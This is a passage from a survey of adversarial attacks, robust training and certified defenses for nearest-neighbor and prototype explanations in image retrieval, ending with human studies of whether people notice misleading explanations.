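Zhou and Patel compared their method with the earlier defenses on ResNet-18 encoders. Every defense in the table trained with 32 PGD steps, and every attack had a budget of 8/255. "Attacked R@1" is R@1 under the misranking attack, which pulls the query toward wrong-class items and away from items of its own class. The next column gives the share of queries whose original nearest item stayed among the first four under the translocation attack.

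| Photographs | Training | Clean R@1 | Attacked R@1 | Nearest item kept in top four | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8 |
| | EST | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| | ACT | 27.5% | 9.4% | 1.0% | 33.9 |
| | Hardness, gradual | 36.5% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 35.9 |
| | Hardness, gradual, with class term | 34.9% | 16.7% | 2.9% | 36.0 |
| Cars (CARS196) | Ordinary | 62.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6 |
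| | EST | 30.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.3 |
| | ACT | 43.4% | 15.3% | 1.6% | 38.6 |
| | Hardness, gradual | 62.3% | 30.7% | 7.9% | 44.9 |
| | Hardness, gradual, with class term | 60.2% | 36.7% | 8.8% | 46.0 |
| Products (SOP) | Ordinary | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0 |
| | EST | 46.0% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 31.7 |
| | ACT | 47.5% | 21.6% | 15.3% | 50.8 |
| | Hardness, gradual | 47.7% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 61.8 |
| | Hardness, gradual, with class term | 46.8% | 39.8% | 45.6% | 61.6 |

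Hardness manipulation had the best overall results on all three datasets and needed less computation. With eight training steps instead of 32, it reached an ERS of 32.4 on the bird dataset, compared with 31.3 for ACT, and a clean R@1 of 38.0%, compared with 30.6%. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that the higher clean accuracy comes largely from how they selected triplets. When they used the same selection with ACT, its clean R@1 rose to 39.4%, but its ERS fell to 24.2.

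The class term slightly improved resistance to most attacks but made the encoder more prone to collapse. With eight training steps on the bird dataset, adding the term raised the targeted mismatch attack's cosine similarity from 0.567 to 0.806.

Kira and colleagues say such defenses lower R@1 by about 15 to 26 points on clean bird and product photographs. The table supports this for ACT, which lost 26.4 points on birds and 15.4 on products, and for hardness manipulation, which lost 15.2 to 19.0 points. The range leaves out the worst result, EST's loss of 45.4 points on birds. Results look much better on cars, which the claim does not cover. Hardness manipulation lost only 0.2 to 2.3 points there. The loss also depends on the number of training steps. With eight steps, EST lost 10.2 points on products.

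### The right class but a different neighbor

An encoder can reliably retrieve the correct label under one attack while another attack changes its nearest neighbors. Zhou and colleagues' ACT experiments on handwritten digits show this most clearly. With a budget of 77/255, the ACT encoder still retrieved the correct digit first for 96.6% of queries under the misranking attack. Under the translocation attack, the original nearest image stayed among the first four for only 1.1% of queries.

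Crowding probably explains much of this. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so any query has many close neighbors of the same digit. Training pulls images of a class together but isn't designed to preserve the order among them. Stanford Online Products has only about five pictures per product, and hardness manipulation kept the nearest item among the first four for about 45% of queries. The two experiments also differ in network, budget and training method, so crowding may not explain the whole difference.

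Even the 45% is lenient, because an item can fall from first to fourth place and still count. It also doesn't cover the other neighbors on the list, so a system that displays five neighbors could keep the first and lose the other four.

### Training several encoders together

Ke's ensemble adversarial training uses several encoders. It splits the training data into as many parts as there are encoders and leaves a different part out of each encoder's training set. For each image, PGD finds one perturbation that moves the image's embeddings in all the encoders away from their clean positions. The encoders then train on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. At test time, each encoder predicts a label, and the method outputs the most common one.

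Ke compared this with a standard adversarial training method adapted from classifiers. The training budget was 16/255. The table gives R@1 for MobileNetV2 encoders on clean images and under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Photographs | Ordinary: clean, attacked | Adversarial training: clean, attacked | Ensemble: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 53.3%, 7.2% | 53.2%, 18.0% | 52.8%, 24.0% |
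| Cars (CARS196) | 51.4%, 5.5% | 40.0%, 14.2% | 54.7%, 22.8% |
| Clothing (In-Shop) | 61.0%, 16.3% | 57.3%, 38.1% | 58.7%, 43.2% |

A simple vote among three separately trained encoders reached 17.9% on attacked bird images, so voting alone does not explain the improvement. Attacking the whole ensemble during training raised this to 21.5%, and giving each encoder different data raised it to 24.0%.

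These figures call for more caution than Zhou and Patel's. Ke's attack reduced the undefended bird encoder's R@1 to 7.2%, while the misranking attack with the same budget reduced that of Zhou and Patel's undefended encoder to zero. The encoders differ, but the gap suggests that Ke's attack was weaker. Ke also chose the vote partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. Such a vote gives little protection against an adaptive attacker, who can replace it with a smooth substitute, as Sitawarin and Wagner did with DkNN, or attack the sum of the encoders' losses, as Ke's own training does. Ke reports no attack designed for the vote. However, each encoder in the ensemble was more robust on its own than the other defenses, so the vote was not the only source of protection.

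An ensemble also complicates the explanation, because each encoder has its own embedding space and neighbor list. The designer must decide which list to show or how to combine them. Ke's results cover retrieval by class and clustering, but not whether the lists stay the same.

### Anchoring an encoder to its original embeddings

The methods so far trained fairly small networks. Robust versions of large encoders such as CLIP usually start from the published weights and try to preserve the embeddings that made the encoder useful. In FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), the training objective is:

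minimize over the encoder's weights: the average over images x of max over r of ‖φ(x + r) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, whose weights stay fixed, and φ is the copy in training. The method needs no class labels. LORE (2025) turns closeness to the original embeddings into an explicit constraint, and its designers also applied it to DINOv2. An earlier method, TeCoA (2023), uses labels, so it has less reason to preserve differences between images of the same class.

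FARE's objective suits neighbor explanations better than a triplet loss does. If the archive keeps its original embeddings and a perturbed query lands within 0.1 of its original clean embedding, the half-gap bound guarantees that its k nearest neighbors stay the same when the distances to the k-th and (k+1)-th neighbors differ by more than 0.2. Recomputing the archive with the new encoder moves the stored cases too, which increases the required gap. A low average loss does not guarantee that any particular query stays within 0.1, and many neighbors are much less than 0.2 apart.

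Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested robust CLIP encoders on image retrieval in *Adversarially robust CLIP models can induce better (robust) perceptual metrics* (2025). Kira and colleagues note that the losses used to train such encoders do not involve rankings, and that nobody had evaluated the encoders on place recognition. Place recognition locates a camera by image retrieval, much like the geolocation systems described earlier.

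### Protecting place-recognition encoders

Kira and colleagues attacked SuperVLAD and BoQ, two place-recognition models built on DINOv2. Their attacker knows the model's weights and all the stored embeddings but can change only the query. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, R@1 fell to 0.0% for SuperVLAD and at most 0.2% for BoQ on each of four test sets. Encoders built on DINOv2 and trained for retrieval can therefore be as fragile as the older convolutional networks.

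Their defense, anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning (ARAFT), adds two terms to the model's usual training loss:

loss = clean metric loss + rank loss + ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here x′ is the perturbed query. The last term is FARE's anchor. The rank loss requires the query to be closer to a photograph of the same place than to the five nearest photographs of other places. It uses a smooth version of the rank:

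soft rank = 1 + Σ σ( (d(x′, p) − d(x′, n)) / 0.05 )

The sum runs over the five negatives n, and σ is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)). For example, if the positive is at 0.50, one negative at 0.45, another at 0.55 and the rest far away, the soft rank is about 1 + 0.73 + 0.27 = 2, which matches the positive's actual rank. The loss grows rapidly once the soft rank exceeds 1.5.

The method chooses the same-place photograph farthest from the query as p. One close positive would be enough for a correct R@1, but training on it would make the loss vanish for most queries and provide little training signal. If the farthest positive outranks every negative, the top of the list contains only correct matches, though their order can still change.

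Training starts with one epoch on clean images, then raises the perturbation budget to 4/255 over five epochs. To detect collapse, the researchers compare the ten nearest neighbors of 256 clean images under the new and original encoders, and stop training if the average overlap drops below 15%. This check compares neighbor identities, but it uses no attacked images and allows more than eight of the ten neighbors to change on average.

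Kira and colleagues decided in advance that the defense could lower clean R@1 on a validation set by at most five points. Their comparison method, plain adversarial training, omits the anchor and uses a simpler ranking loss. It never produced a robust model within that limit. ARAFT reached an average R@1 of 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ across attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. Plain adversarial training surpassed these figures only after its clean R@1 fell by 14.3 and 13.0 points, respectively.

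The next table gives the average R@1 over the four test sets, using the most robust version from each method.

| Model | Training | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | Original | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Plain adversarial | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| | ARAFT | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| BoQ | Original | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Plain adversarial | 63.4% | 47.2% | about 31.6% |
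| | ARAFT | 74.3% | 49.8% | 26.0% |

ARAFT is as robust as plain adversarial training at the smaller attack budget and less robust at 4/255, but its clean accuracy is about ten points higher. At 8/255, the budget Zhou and Patel used, its accuracy under attack was at most 6.4% on any test set.

The five-point limit did not hold under unfamiliar conditions. On unattacked images, ARAFT lost 1.6 to 2.5 points on Pittsburgh street photographs. It lost 17 to 24 points on two test sets with large changes in season and lighting, about as much as the earlier methods it was meant to improve on. Some of the loss comes from the additional training, since a version of SuperVLAD trained the same way without attacks lost 6.5 points on one of those sets and 1.8 on the other.

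The anchor had the largest effect on clean accuracy. Without it, no version of SuperVLAD stayed within the five-point limit. Choosing the farthest positive instead of the closest raised the validation score by 5.2 points. Training also had to update the whole network, because freezing even four of DINOv2's processing blocks left practically no robustness within the limit.

The evaluation was stronger than in most earlier work. Kira and colleagues attacked the ranking directly and avoided a common flaw in attacks based on the triplet loss. This loss is zero for a query that is safely correct, so it provides no gradient and the attack may never start. They removed the cutoff at zero so that the attack could start on every query. For SuperVLAD, increasing the attack from 100 to 500 steps or adding restarts did not change the result, and a budget of about 32/255 reduced R@1 to zero, as expected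 if the gradients are informative. They ran these checks only on SuperVLAD, and they did not try gradient-free attacks or attacks transferred from another model.

For three of the test sets, R@1 again measures only whether the nearest photograph shows the right place. In SPED, the fourth, each query has exactly one correct stored photograph, so a correct answer also means that the attack failed to replace it as the nearest neighbor. With ARAFT, SuperVLAD retrieved the correct photograph first for 68.9% of clean queries, but for only 45.1% under attack with a budget of 2/255 and 22.4% with 4/255. Attacks with the smaller budget thus displaced the correct photograph in about a third of the cases where the model had originally found it, and attacks with the larger budget did so in about two thirds.

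## Guarantees that retrieved neighbors cannot change

Robust training makes attacks harder, but a stronger attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the result. Researchers have certified the predicted label, the class of the nearest stored case and the full neighbor list. Only a certificate for the full list protects everything the user sees in a neighbor explanation.

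### From a safe embedding distance to a safe input change

To turn the swap distance into a limit on pixel changes, we need a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, that bounds how much the encoder φ can amplify any change r to any input x:

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖r‖

If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of size e moves the embedding by at most L · e. If s is the smallest distance the embedding must move before a case off the list replaces one on it, the list stays the same for every e < s / L.

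Half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances can replace s, because s is never smaller than that. If the gap is 0.10 and L = 5, the list stays the same as long as the embedding moves less than 0.05, which holds for every input change below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01.

That is a very small change. A 224 × 224 color photograph has 150,528 pixel values, each scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Changing six of them by one step out of 255 gives a Euclidean length of 0.0096, and changing a seventh exceeds the limit. Changing every value by one step gives a length of 1.52, about 150 times the limit.

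The certificate guarantees which cases are on the list but not their order. To guarantee the order too, each gap between consecutive neighbors must pass the same test. The test can also use cosine scores. For embeddings of length 1, *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves that moving the query's embedding by a straight-line distance t changes each score by at most t, so the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2t.

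A small enough L is hard to find. Multiplying together the maximum stretch factors of all the layers always gives a valid L, but 50 layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 give an L of over 600 million. Designers can instead constrain the encoder to keep L small. *LipSim* (2023) builds an image-similarity measure with L = 1 and certifies which of two images is closer to a reference, which is the same comparison as between an insider and an outsider. Reducing L helps only if the gaps shrink by less than L does. For example, dividing every embedding by ten reduces both L and the gaps tenfold, so the guarantee does not improve.

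*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) encourages a small L by adding noise to training images and penalizing the encoder when the noise moves their embeddings too far. This may improve robustness, but checking random samples does not prove that the bound holds everywhere. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) replaces the worst-case bound with an assumption about the encoder's average sensitivity, so its guarantee for the K nearest neighbors holds with high probability, not for every input.

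In *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning*, Touza (2026) proves certificates for both the label and the full list of neighbors, using a distance whose feature weights vary across the input space. The constant corresponding to L must hold for every distance function the training procedure could produce. With the settings in Touza's experiments, the formula for this constant gives a value above 2,000, so a gap of 0.10 protects the list only against changes smaller than 0.000025.

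### Near-ties in a dense archive

Many stored cases can be almost equally far from a query. If they are spread evenly around it in D dimensions, the average difference in distance between the k-th neighbor and the next is roughly the k-th neighbor's distance divided by k · D. This gap shrinks as D grows because a slightly larger radius then encloses much more space. With D = 20 and the fifth neighbor at distance 0.5, the average gap is about 0.005. If L = 5, the half-gap certificate then covers input changes only up to 0.0005, which is less than one step in a single pixel value. Near-duplicate photographs can reduce the gap almost to zero.

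Ending the list at a wide gap gives a larger guarantee. If the six nearest cases are at distances 0.40, 0.42, 0.43, 0.58, 0.585 and 0.59, the gap is 0.15 after the third case and 0.005 after the fifth. Showing three neighbors instead of five makes the half-gap guarantee 30 times larger.

Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, also argue that near-ties can make the safe radius arbitrarily small. Their alternative fine-tunes the network for each query so that adding a small trigger pattern to the query makes the network assign it to a dummy class. It then adds the trigger to the stored images and retrieves those that the network most confidently assigns to that class. They claim a larger safe radius for the full list, but their argument assumes a sufficient margin and a known Lipschitz constant, and it shows only that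 a slightly altered query stays in the dummy class. Altering the query would also change the fine-tuning, and the stated conditions do not limit how much that could change the ranking of the stored images.

### RetrievalGuard and the class of the nearest case

Randomized smoothing gives a bound for any encoder, including one with no useful L. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, add Gaussian noise to an image many times, compute the embedding of each noisy copy and use the average:

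g(x) = average of φ(x + z), where each value of z has standard deviation σ

Two similar images produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their average embeddings must be close even if the original encoder is erratic. If no embedding is longer than F, an input change r moves the average by at most:

2F · ( 2Φ(‖r‖ / 2σ) − 1 )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

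RetrievalGuard then measures the margin d, which is the distance to the nearest wrong-class case minus the distance to the nearest correct-class case. If d is positive, the nearest case has the correct class, and this remains true until the average embedding moves by at least d/2. Combining the two bounds gives a certified radius of:

2σ · Φ⁻¹( 1/2 + d / 8F )

With F = 1, σ = 1 and d = 0.4, the radius is about 0.25. The certificate guarantees only the class of the nearest case. Wu and colleagues note that the case itself might change, so one red fox could replace another. The certificate guarantees the case itself only when the archive holds a single case of the correct class.

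The formula also caps the radius at 1.35σ, because embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The largest σ in the experiments was 1, so even the largest possible margin would not cover every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 1/255, since these can have a length of 1.52.

Wu and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-50 encoder on Stanford Online Products. More noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered the share of queries certified at small radii. Training the encoder on noisy images improved the results at every noise level.

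Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so the method estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which takes about three minutes per image. To be 99% confident, it subtracts about 0.068 from the margin to allow for sampling error when the embeddings have 128 dimensions. About 4% of queries appeared to retrieve the correct class but had margins too small to certify. With 10,000 copies, this share rose to 14%.

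The same approach could certify a full list by replacing the class margin with the gap after the k-th neighbor, but Wu and colleagues leave k-nearest-neighbor retrieval to future work. Near-ties would require far more computation. Reducing the sampling allowance to 0.005, the average gap in the example above, would take about 185 times as many copies, or more than nine hours per image. Even with no sampling error, a gap of 0.005 gives a radius of only 0.003 at σ = 1.

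### Certifying the nearest item itself

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the identity of the nearest item. Their system retrieves the caption whose embedding is most similar to that of a photograph. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the photograph's clean embedding and the embeddings of its noisy copies, and let s be the smallest swap distance between the top caption and any other. The certified radius is:

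σ · [ Φ⁻¹( (1 + c) / 2 ) − Φ⁻¹( (1 + √(1 − s²)) / 2 ) ]

With σ = 0.25, c = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the radius is about 0.037. If s is only 0.05, the certificate gives no guarantee unless c exceeds 0.99875, which requires that the noise barely affect the embedding.

Xia and colleagues improved c without retraining the encoder by adding one network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the embedding. The table shows the share of photographs from the COCO dataset whose top caption was both correct and certified, with σ = 0.25.

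| Encoder | Correct without smoothing | Certified at 0.125 | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.1% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 0.100 |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.7% | 27.3% | 20.6% | 16.0% | 0.141 |

They also report results for the top five captions, but these certify only that a correct caption stays among the five, so the other four can change.

Labels were much easier to certify than captions. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, the SigLIP 2 system certified 85.6% of labels for photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, but only 10.5% of top captions on COCO. The tasks differ, but Xia and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to dense, overlapping captions, whose embeddings are much closer together than the learned class prototypes.

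### Exact results for linear distances

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, avoid a loose Lipschitz bound by using a Mahalanobis distance:

d_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

The matrix M sets how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. Writing M = GᵀG shows that this is the squared Euclidean distance after a linear encoder multiplies each input by G. For an insider b and an outsider a, the smallest input change that makes them equally distant from x is:

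( d_M(x, a) − d_M(x, b) ) / ( 2 ‖M(a − b)‖ )

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary swap distance.

The formula can give a much larger guarantee than dividing by L. Suppose the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so L = 10. The query is at (0, 0), the insider at (0, 1) and the outsider at (0, −1.2). The swap distance in the embedding space is 0.1, so the Lipschitz certificate covers changes up to 0.01. The exact answer is 0.1, because this swap depends only on the second coordinate, which the encoder doesn't stretch.

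Wang and colleagues combine these distances across pairs to certify the label chosen by a vote among K neighbors. Their training method chooses M to increase the certified distance, using pairs of nearby cases from the same class and from different classes. Compared with earlier metric-learning methods, it improved certified robustness on six datasets without raising the error on clean inputs. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) presents a method that similarly enlarges the region in which the nearest neighbor's label cannot change.

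Taking the smallest value of the formula over all insider-outsider pairs would certify the list exactly, although neither method is designed to protect it. This does not directly cover a deep encoder, because its swap conditions are not linear in the pixels. If M is learned on top of a deep encoder, the certificate covers only how far the encoder's output can move, so a guarantee for pixels still requires L.

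### Votes that survive a poisoned archive

The certificates described so far assume that the attacker alters only the query. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) certifies labels when the attacker can add, remove or alter stored cases. Each poisoned case can replace at most one neighbor, so at worst it moves one vote from the winning class to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two.

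Suppose five neighbors vote four to one for coyote over red fox. One poisoned case can make the vote three to two, and coyote still wins. Two can make it two to three, so the certificate covers one poisoned case. If a tie counts as a loss, a vote of A to B is safe against this many poisoned cases:

⌈(A − B) / 2⌉ − 1

The argument holds wherever the attacker puts the cases, but it assumes that the attack doesn't affect the encoder. This may be false if the encoder is also trained on the poisoned images, so Jia and colleagues mainly used hand-designed image features. When they instead used CLIP, which they assumed was not poisoned, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned cases rose by 43.0 points.

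A list of neighbors short enough for a person to read can protect a label against very few poisoned cases. If all five neighbors in a list agree, the label is protected against two poisoned cases. The experiments used k = 5,000, which can protect a unanimous label against about 2,500.

A variant that counts all neighbors within a fixed radius allows a stronger guarantee for groups of queries. Suppose one query is correctly labeled fox and another coyote, each with a lead of five votes, and the attacker can alter three cases. The attacker can flip either label but not both. Three new wrong-class cases could cut both leads to two votes, but flipping both labels would still require removing two foxes and two coyotes, one more case than the attacker can remove. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned cases, certifying queries jointly raised certified accuracy by 15.1 points.

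No comparable certificate can guarantee that the full list stays unchanged under insertions, because an attacker who can place one case exactly at the query's embedding can always get it onto the list. But by the counting argument, inserting m poisoned cases leaves at least k − m of the original neighbors on the list.

### What each method guarantees

The guarantees differ in how much of an explanation they protect:

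| Method | What the attacker changes | What cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound with the gap after the k-th neighbor | Query | Full neighbor list, but not its order |
| RetrievalGuard, from Wu and colleagues | Query | Class of the nearest case |
| Feature-space smoothing, from Xia and colleagues | Query | Identity of the nearest item, but not the rest of the list |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance, from Wang and colleagues | Query | Label |
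| Vote counting, from Jia and colleagues | Stored cases | Label |

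## What the attacks imply for trusting neighbor explanations

Someone who accepts a neighbor list as the reason for a label may be relying on any of three claims:

- The displayed cases determined the output.
- The list would stay the same if the input changed slightly.
- The cases resemble the query in ways a person can see.

Each claim can be true while the others are false, so an attack that disproves one may leave the others intact.

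### Which attacks bear on which claim

In a neighbor-voting classifier, the displayed cases determine the output even during an attack. When Sitawarin and Wagner altered a handwritten six so that DkNN labeled it "five", the fives on the list had cast votes. A case that an attacker plants in the archive votes too. But the list accurately shows only the last step, the vote. It doesn't show why the encoder placed the query near those cases, and that placement is what the perturbation changed.

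With post-hoc lookup, the displayed cases don't determine the label, even without an attack. Prototype networks are an intermediate case because they compute class scores from similarities to the prototypes. In ProtoViT, even the car patches that replaced bird prototypes contributed to the predictions.

| Attack | The cases determined the output | The list survives a small input change | The cases visibly resemble the query |
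|---|---|---|---|
| Altered query, neighbor vote | Still true | False | Can fail |
| Altered query, post-hoc lookup | Never true | False | Can fail |
| Feature collision in the archive | True in a neighbor vote | Not tested | Fails when a dog explains a fish |
| Car patches as bird prototypes | Still true | Not tested | False |

### From manipulability to distrust

The argument that people should distrust neighbor explanations because attackers can manipulate them has four premises:

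1. An attacker can replace the neighbors without changing the label or visibly changing the input.
2. If the input looks the same and the label is the same, a good explanation should stay the same.
3. Users cannot tell from the list that someone has manipulated it.
4. People should not rely on evidence that someone else can replace without their noticing.

It concludes that people should not rely on neighbor lists as reasons for predictions.

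The evidence for premise 1 is good but indirect. It comes mostly from prototype networks and influence rankings, and some of the attacks on digits made changes a person could see.

Premise 2 is the most disputed. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to a similar premise about explanations that score the parts of an input. They argue that a changed explanation may correctly reflect a change in the model's reasoning. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because a model with two classes would give the same label half the time even if it picked labels at random.

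This objection holds for a neighbor vote. If the five coyotes that vote change, an accurate explanation has to show the new five, so the instability is a fault of the classifier, not of the explanation. The objection is much weaker for post-hoc lookup, where the neighbors can change while every class score stays the same. The new list then reflects a real change in the embedding, but that change did not affect the decision.

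Whether premise 4 holds depends on what the user wants from the list and who could interfere with it. Someone who can verify that a vote took place may reasonably rely on the list to learn which cases contributed to it, even if the list is unstable. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that a neighbor list alone is poor evidence that a prediction rests on features a person would recognize, but it doesn't support general distrust of neighbor lists.

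*Birds look like cars* similarly argues that prototype networks offer no stronger guarantee of correctness than other deep networks, and that their apparent interpretability can create a "false sense of security". It still describes prototypes as useful for visualizing a network and questioning its reasoning.

### Whether people notice misleading cases

Premise 3 is a claim about people, so testing it requires human studies. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nobody had attacked the models. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and tried to choose the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants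 had to rely on the explanations.

The table shows the results for bird photographs. GradCAM and BagNet explain a prediction by highlighting regions of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show prototypes. The last column covers images the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer chosen from four |
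|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, since participants accepted correct predictions about 20 points more often than wrong ones. For ProtoTree the difference was only about 3 points. Misunderstanding of decision trees probably doesn't explain the small difference, since participants scored 86.5% on a separate test of how a simple one works.

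Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the image. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was not statistically significant. A model's similarity scores can therefore disagree with people's judgments of similarity even without an attack.

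Kim and colleagues acknowledge the small groups and the lack of bird experts as limits of the studies. They also simplified the displays because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the models' similarity values. These objections mainly affect the similarity ratings and matter less for the finding that people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

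Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, studied whole-image neighbors, which are more like the lists that a retrieval classifier displays. They recruited 60 people without special knowledge of birds and gave each 30 photographs, drawn from 300 the model had classified correctly and 300 it had misclassified. Each photograph came with the predicted species and five training images. For 33 participants, all five images showed the predicted species. The other 27 saw the nearest image from each of the model's five most probable species.

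Participants rejected 22.28% of the model's errors when they saw images of the predicted species only, and 49.31% when they saw one image from each of five species. With the five-species display, they also accepted fewer correct predictions (79.78% instead of 90.99%), but overall accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%.

An attack that makes every neighbor agree with a wrong label produces the same kind of display that led people to miss nearly four fifths of the errors in this study. Real attacks could be easier or harder to notice. The study's errors often involved species that look alike, while an attacker might retrieve dogs for a picture of a car. Showing several probable classes could help against an attack too, unless the attacker also pushes the true class out of the top five.

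Neighbors can also affect how people judge a mistake. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an experiment by Kenny and colleagues with misclassified handwritten digits. People who saw the nearest neighbors judged the errors to be "less incorrect" than people who saw no explanation did. *EPIC* (2025) found that users of its prototype explanations recognized correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones.

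Other studies found benefits. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues report that showing an image's neighbors helped people predict whether a classifier would label it correctly. The neighbors also seemed to influence how people classified the image themselves. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 25 people who saw prototypes for a simulated racing car anticipated its failures better than 25 people who saw none. These results show that unmanipulated examples can be useful, but they don't show that people can recognize manipulated ones.

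The evidence on deliberate manipulation comes from other kinds of explanation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers altered feature-importance scores to push people toward unfair decisions. People's decisions changed, but they rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that relied on prohibited features such as race or gender. Among 41 participants, a misleading explanation made trust in the model 9.8 times more likely.

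Premise 3 is plausible for users without special expertise, but no published study appears to have tested it directly by showing people neighbors chosen by an attacker and measuring how often they noticed.

### Three objections

Neighbor explanations are sometimes used where there is no attacker. A biologist sorting her own photographs has no reason to manipulate them, and the coordinated pixel changes an attack needs almost never arise by chance. A successful attack in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that her lists of neighbors are unreliable in everyday use.

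One reply is that ordinary file handling can disturb an explanation, as JPEG compression did for ProtoPNet after training on partly compressed images. A more general reply is that the system's provider, rather than an intruder, may have the motive. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan has little reason to give the applicant an explanation that would help overturn the refusal. But the biologist's situation is cooperative, so the objection largely stands for her.

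**Swapping neighbors of the same class that are almost equally close to the query may be harmless.** If an attack replaces one photograph of a coyote with an almost identical one, the user learns the same thing from either.

Cases at the same distance from the query can be very different from each other. For example, two cases that are each 0.5 from the query are 1.0 apart if they lie on directly opposite sides of it. The harm also depends on how people use the list of neighbors. Suppose a doctor looks up how the five most similar patients responded to a treatment, and four of them recovered. An attack that instead retrieves five other patients with the same diagnosis, only one of whom recovered, doesn't change the label but could change the doctor's decision. Vadillo and colleagues make a similar point about predictive maintenance, where knowing why a machine will fail may matter more than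 knowing that it will.

Robust training may remove the problem. It makes attacks harder, and an encoder that ignores tiny pixel changes might also arrange images more as people do.

So far, however, such training has protected the neighbors' class much better than their identity. Certificates give firmer protection, but for photographs they usually cover only very small changes. Neither method stops someone from editing the archive or makes the neighbors found by a post-hoc lookup the cause of the label. A future encoder could still make neighbor lists stable enough for a particular use, so operators should test the stability of each system's lists.

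### Developers, auditors and people contesting a decision

A developer debugging a model usually wants to find its faults and can inspect the encoder, the archive and every prototype. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a ProtoPNet that researchers deliberately trained on bird photographs containing misleading patches. They looked through its 1,509 prototypes and found 27 that clearly focused on those patches. The examples were useful because the fault was visible and nobody was hiding it. The developer's main risk is data or models from outside suppliers, which may contain planted cases or backdoors.

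An auditor cannot assume that a company wants to reveal its model's faults. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack in which a biased model behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that two common explanation methods use, which hides its bias from auditors. They also report Merrer and Trédan's finding that a remote service can hide its true reasons, and that detecting this would take an impractical number of queries. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor often learns more by testing the decisions directly than by testing the explanations.

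When a system decides by neighbor vote, an auditor with access to the encoder, the archive and the voting rule can recompute the list and the label and confirm that the displayed cases voted. The auditor must also confirm that the company uses the same system for its real decisions. With post-hoc lookup, recomputing the list proves only that the search returned those cases.

A person contesting a decision is in the weakest position, because they typically see only one list of neighbors and cannot recompute it. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 a year and has held the same job for two years. The bank's archive contains an approved applicant with $31,000 and five years, and a refused applicant with $36,000 and two years. If one year in the job counts as much as $1,000 of income, the approved applicant is nearer (a distance of about 3.2, versus 6). If one year counts as much as $5,000, the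 refused applicant is nearer (6, versus about 15).

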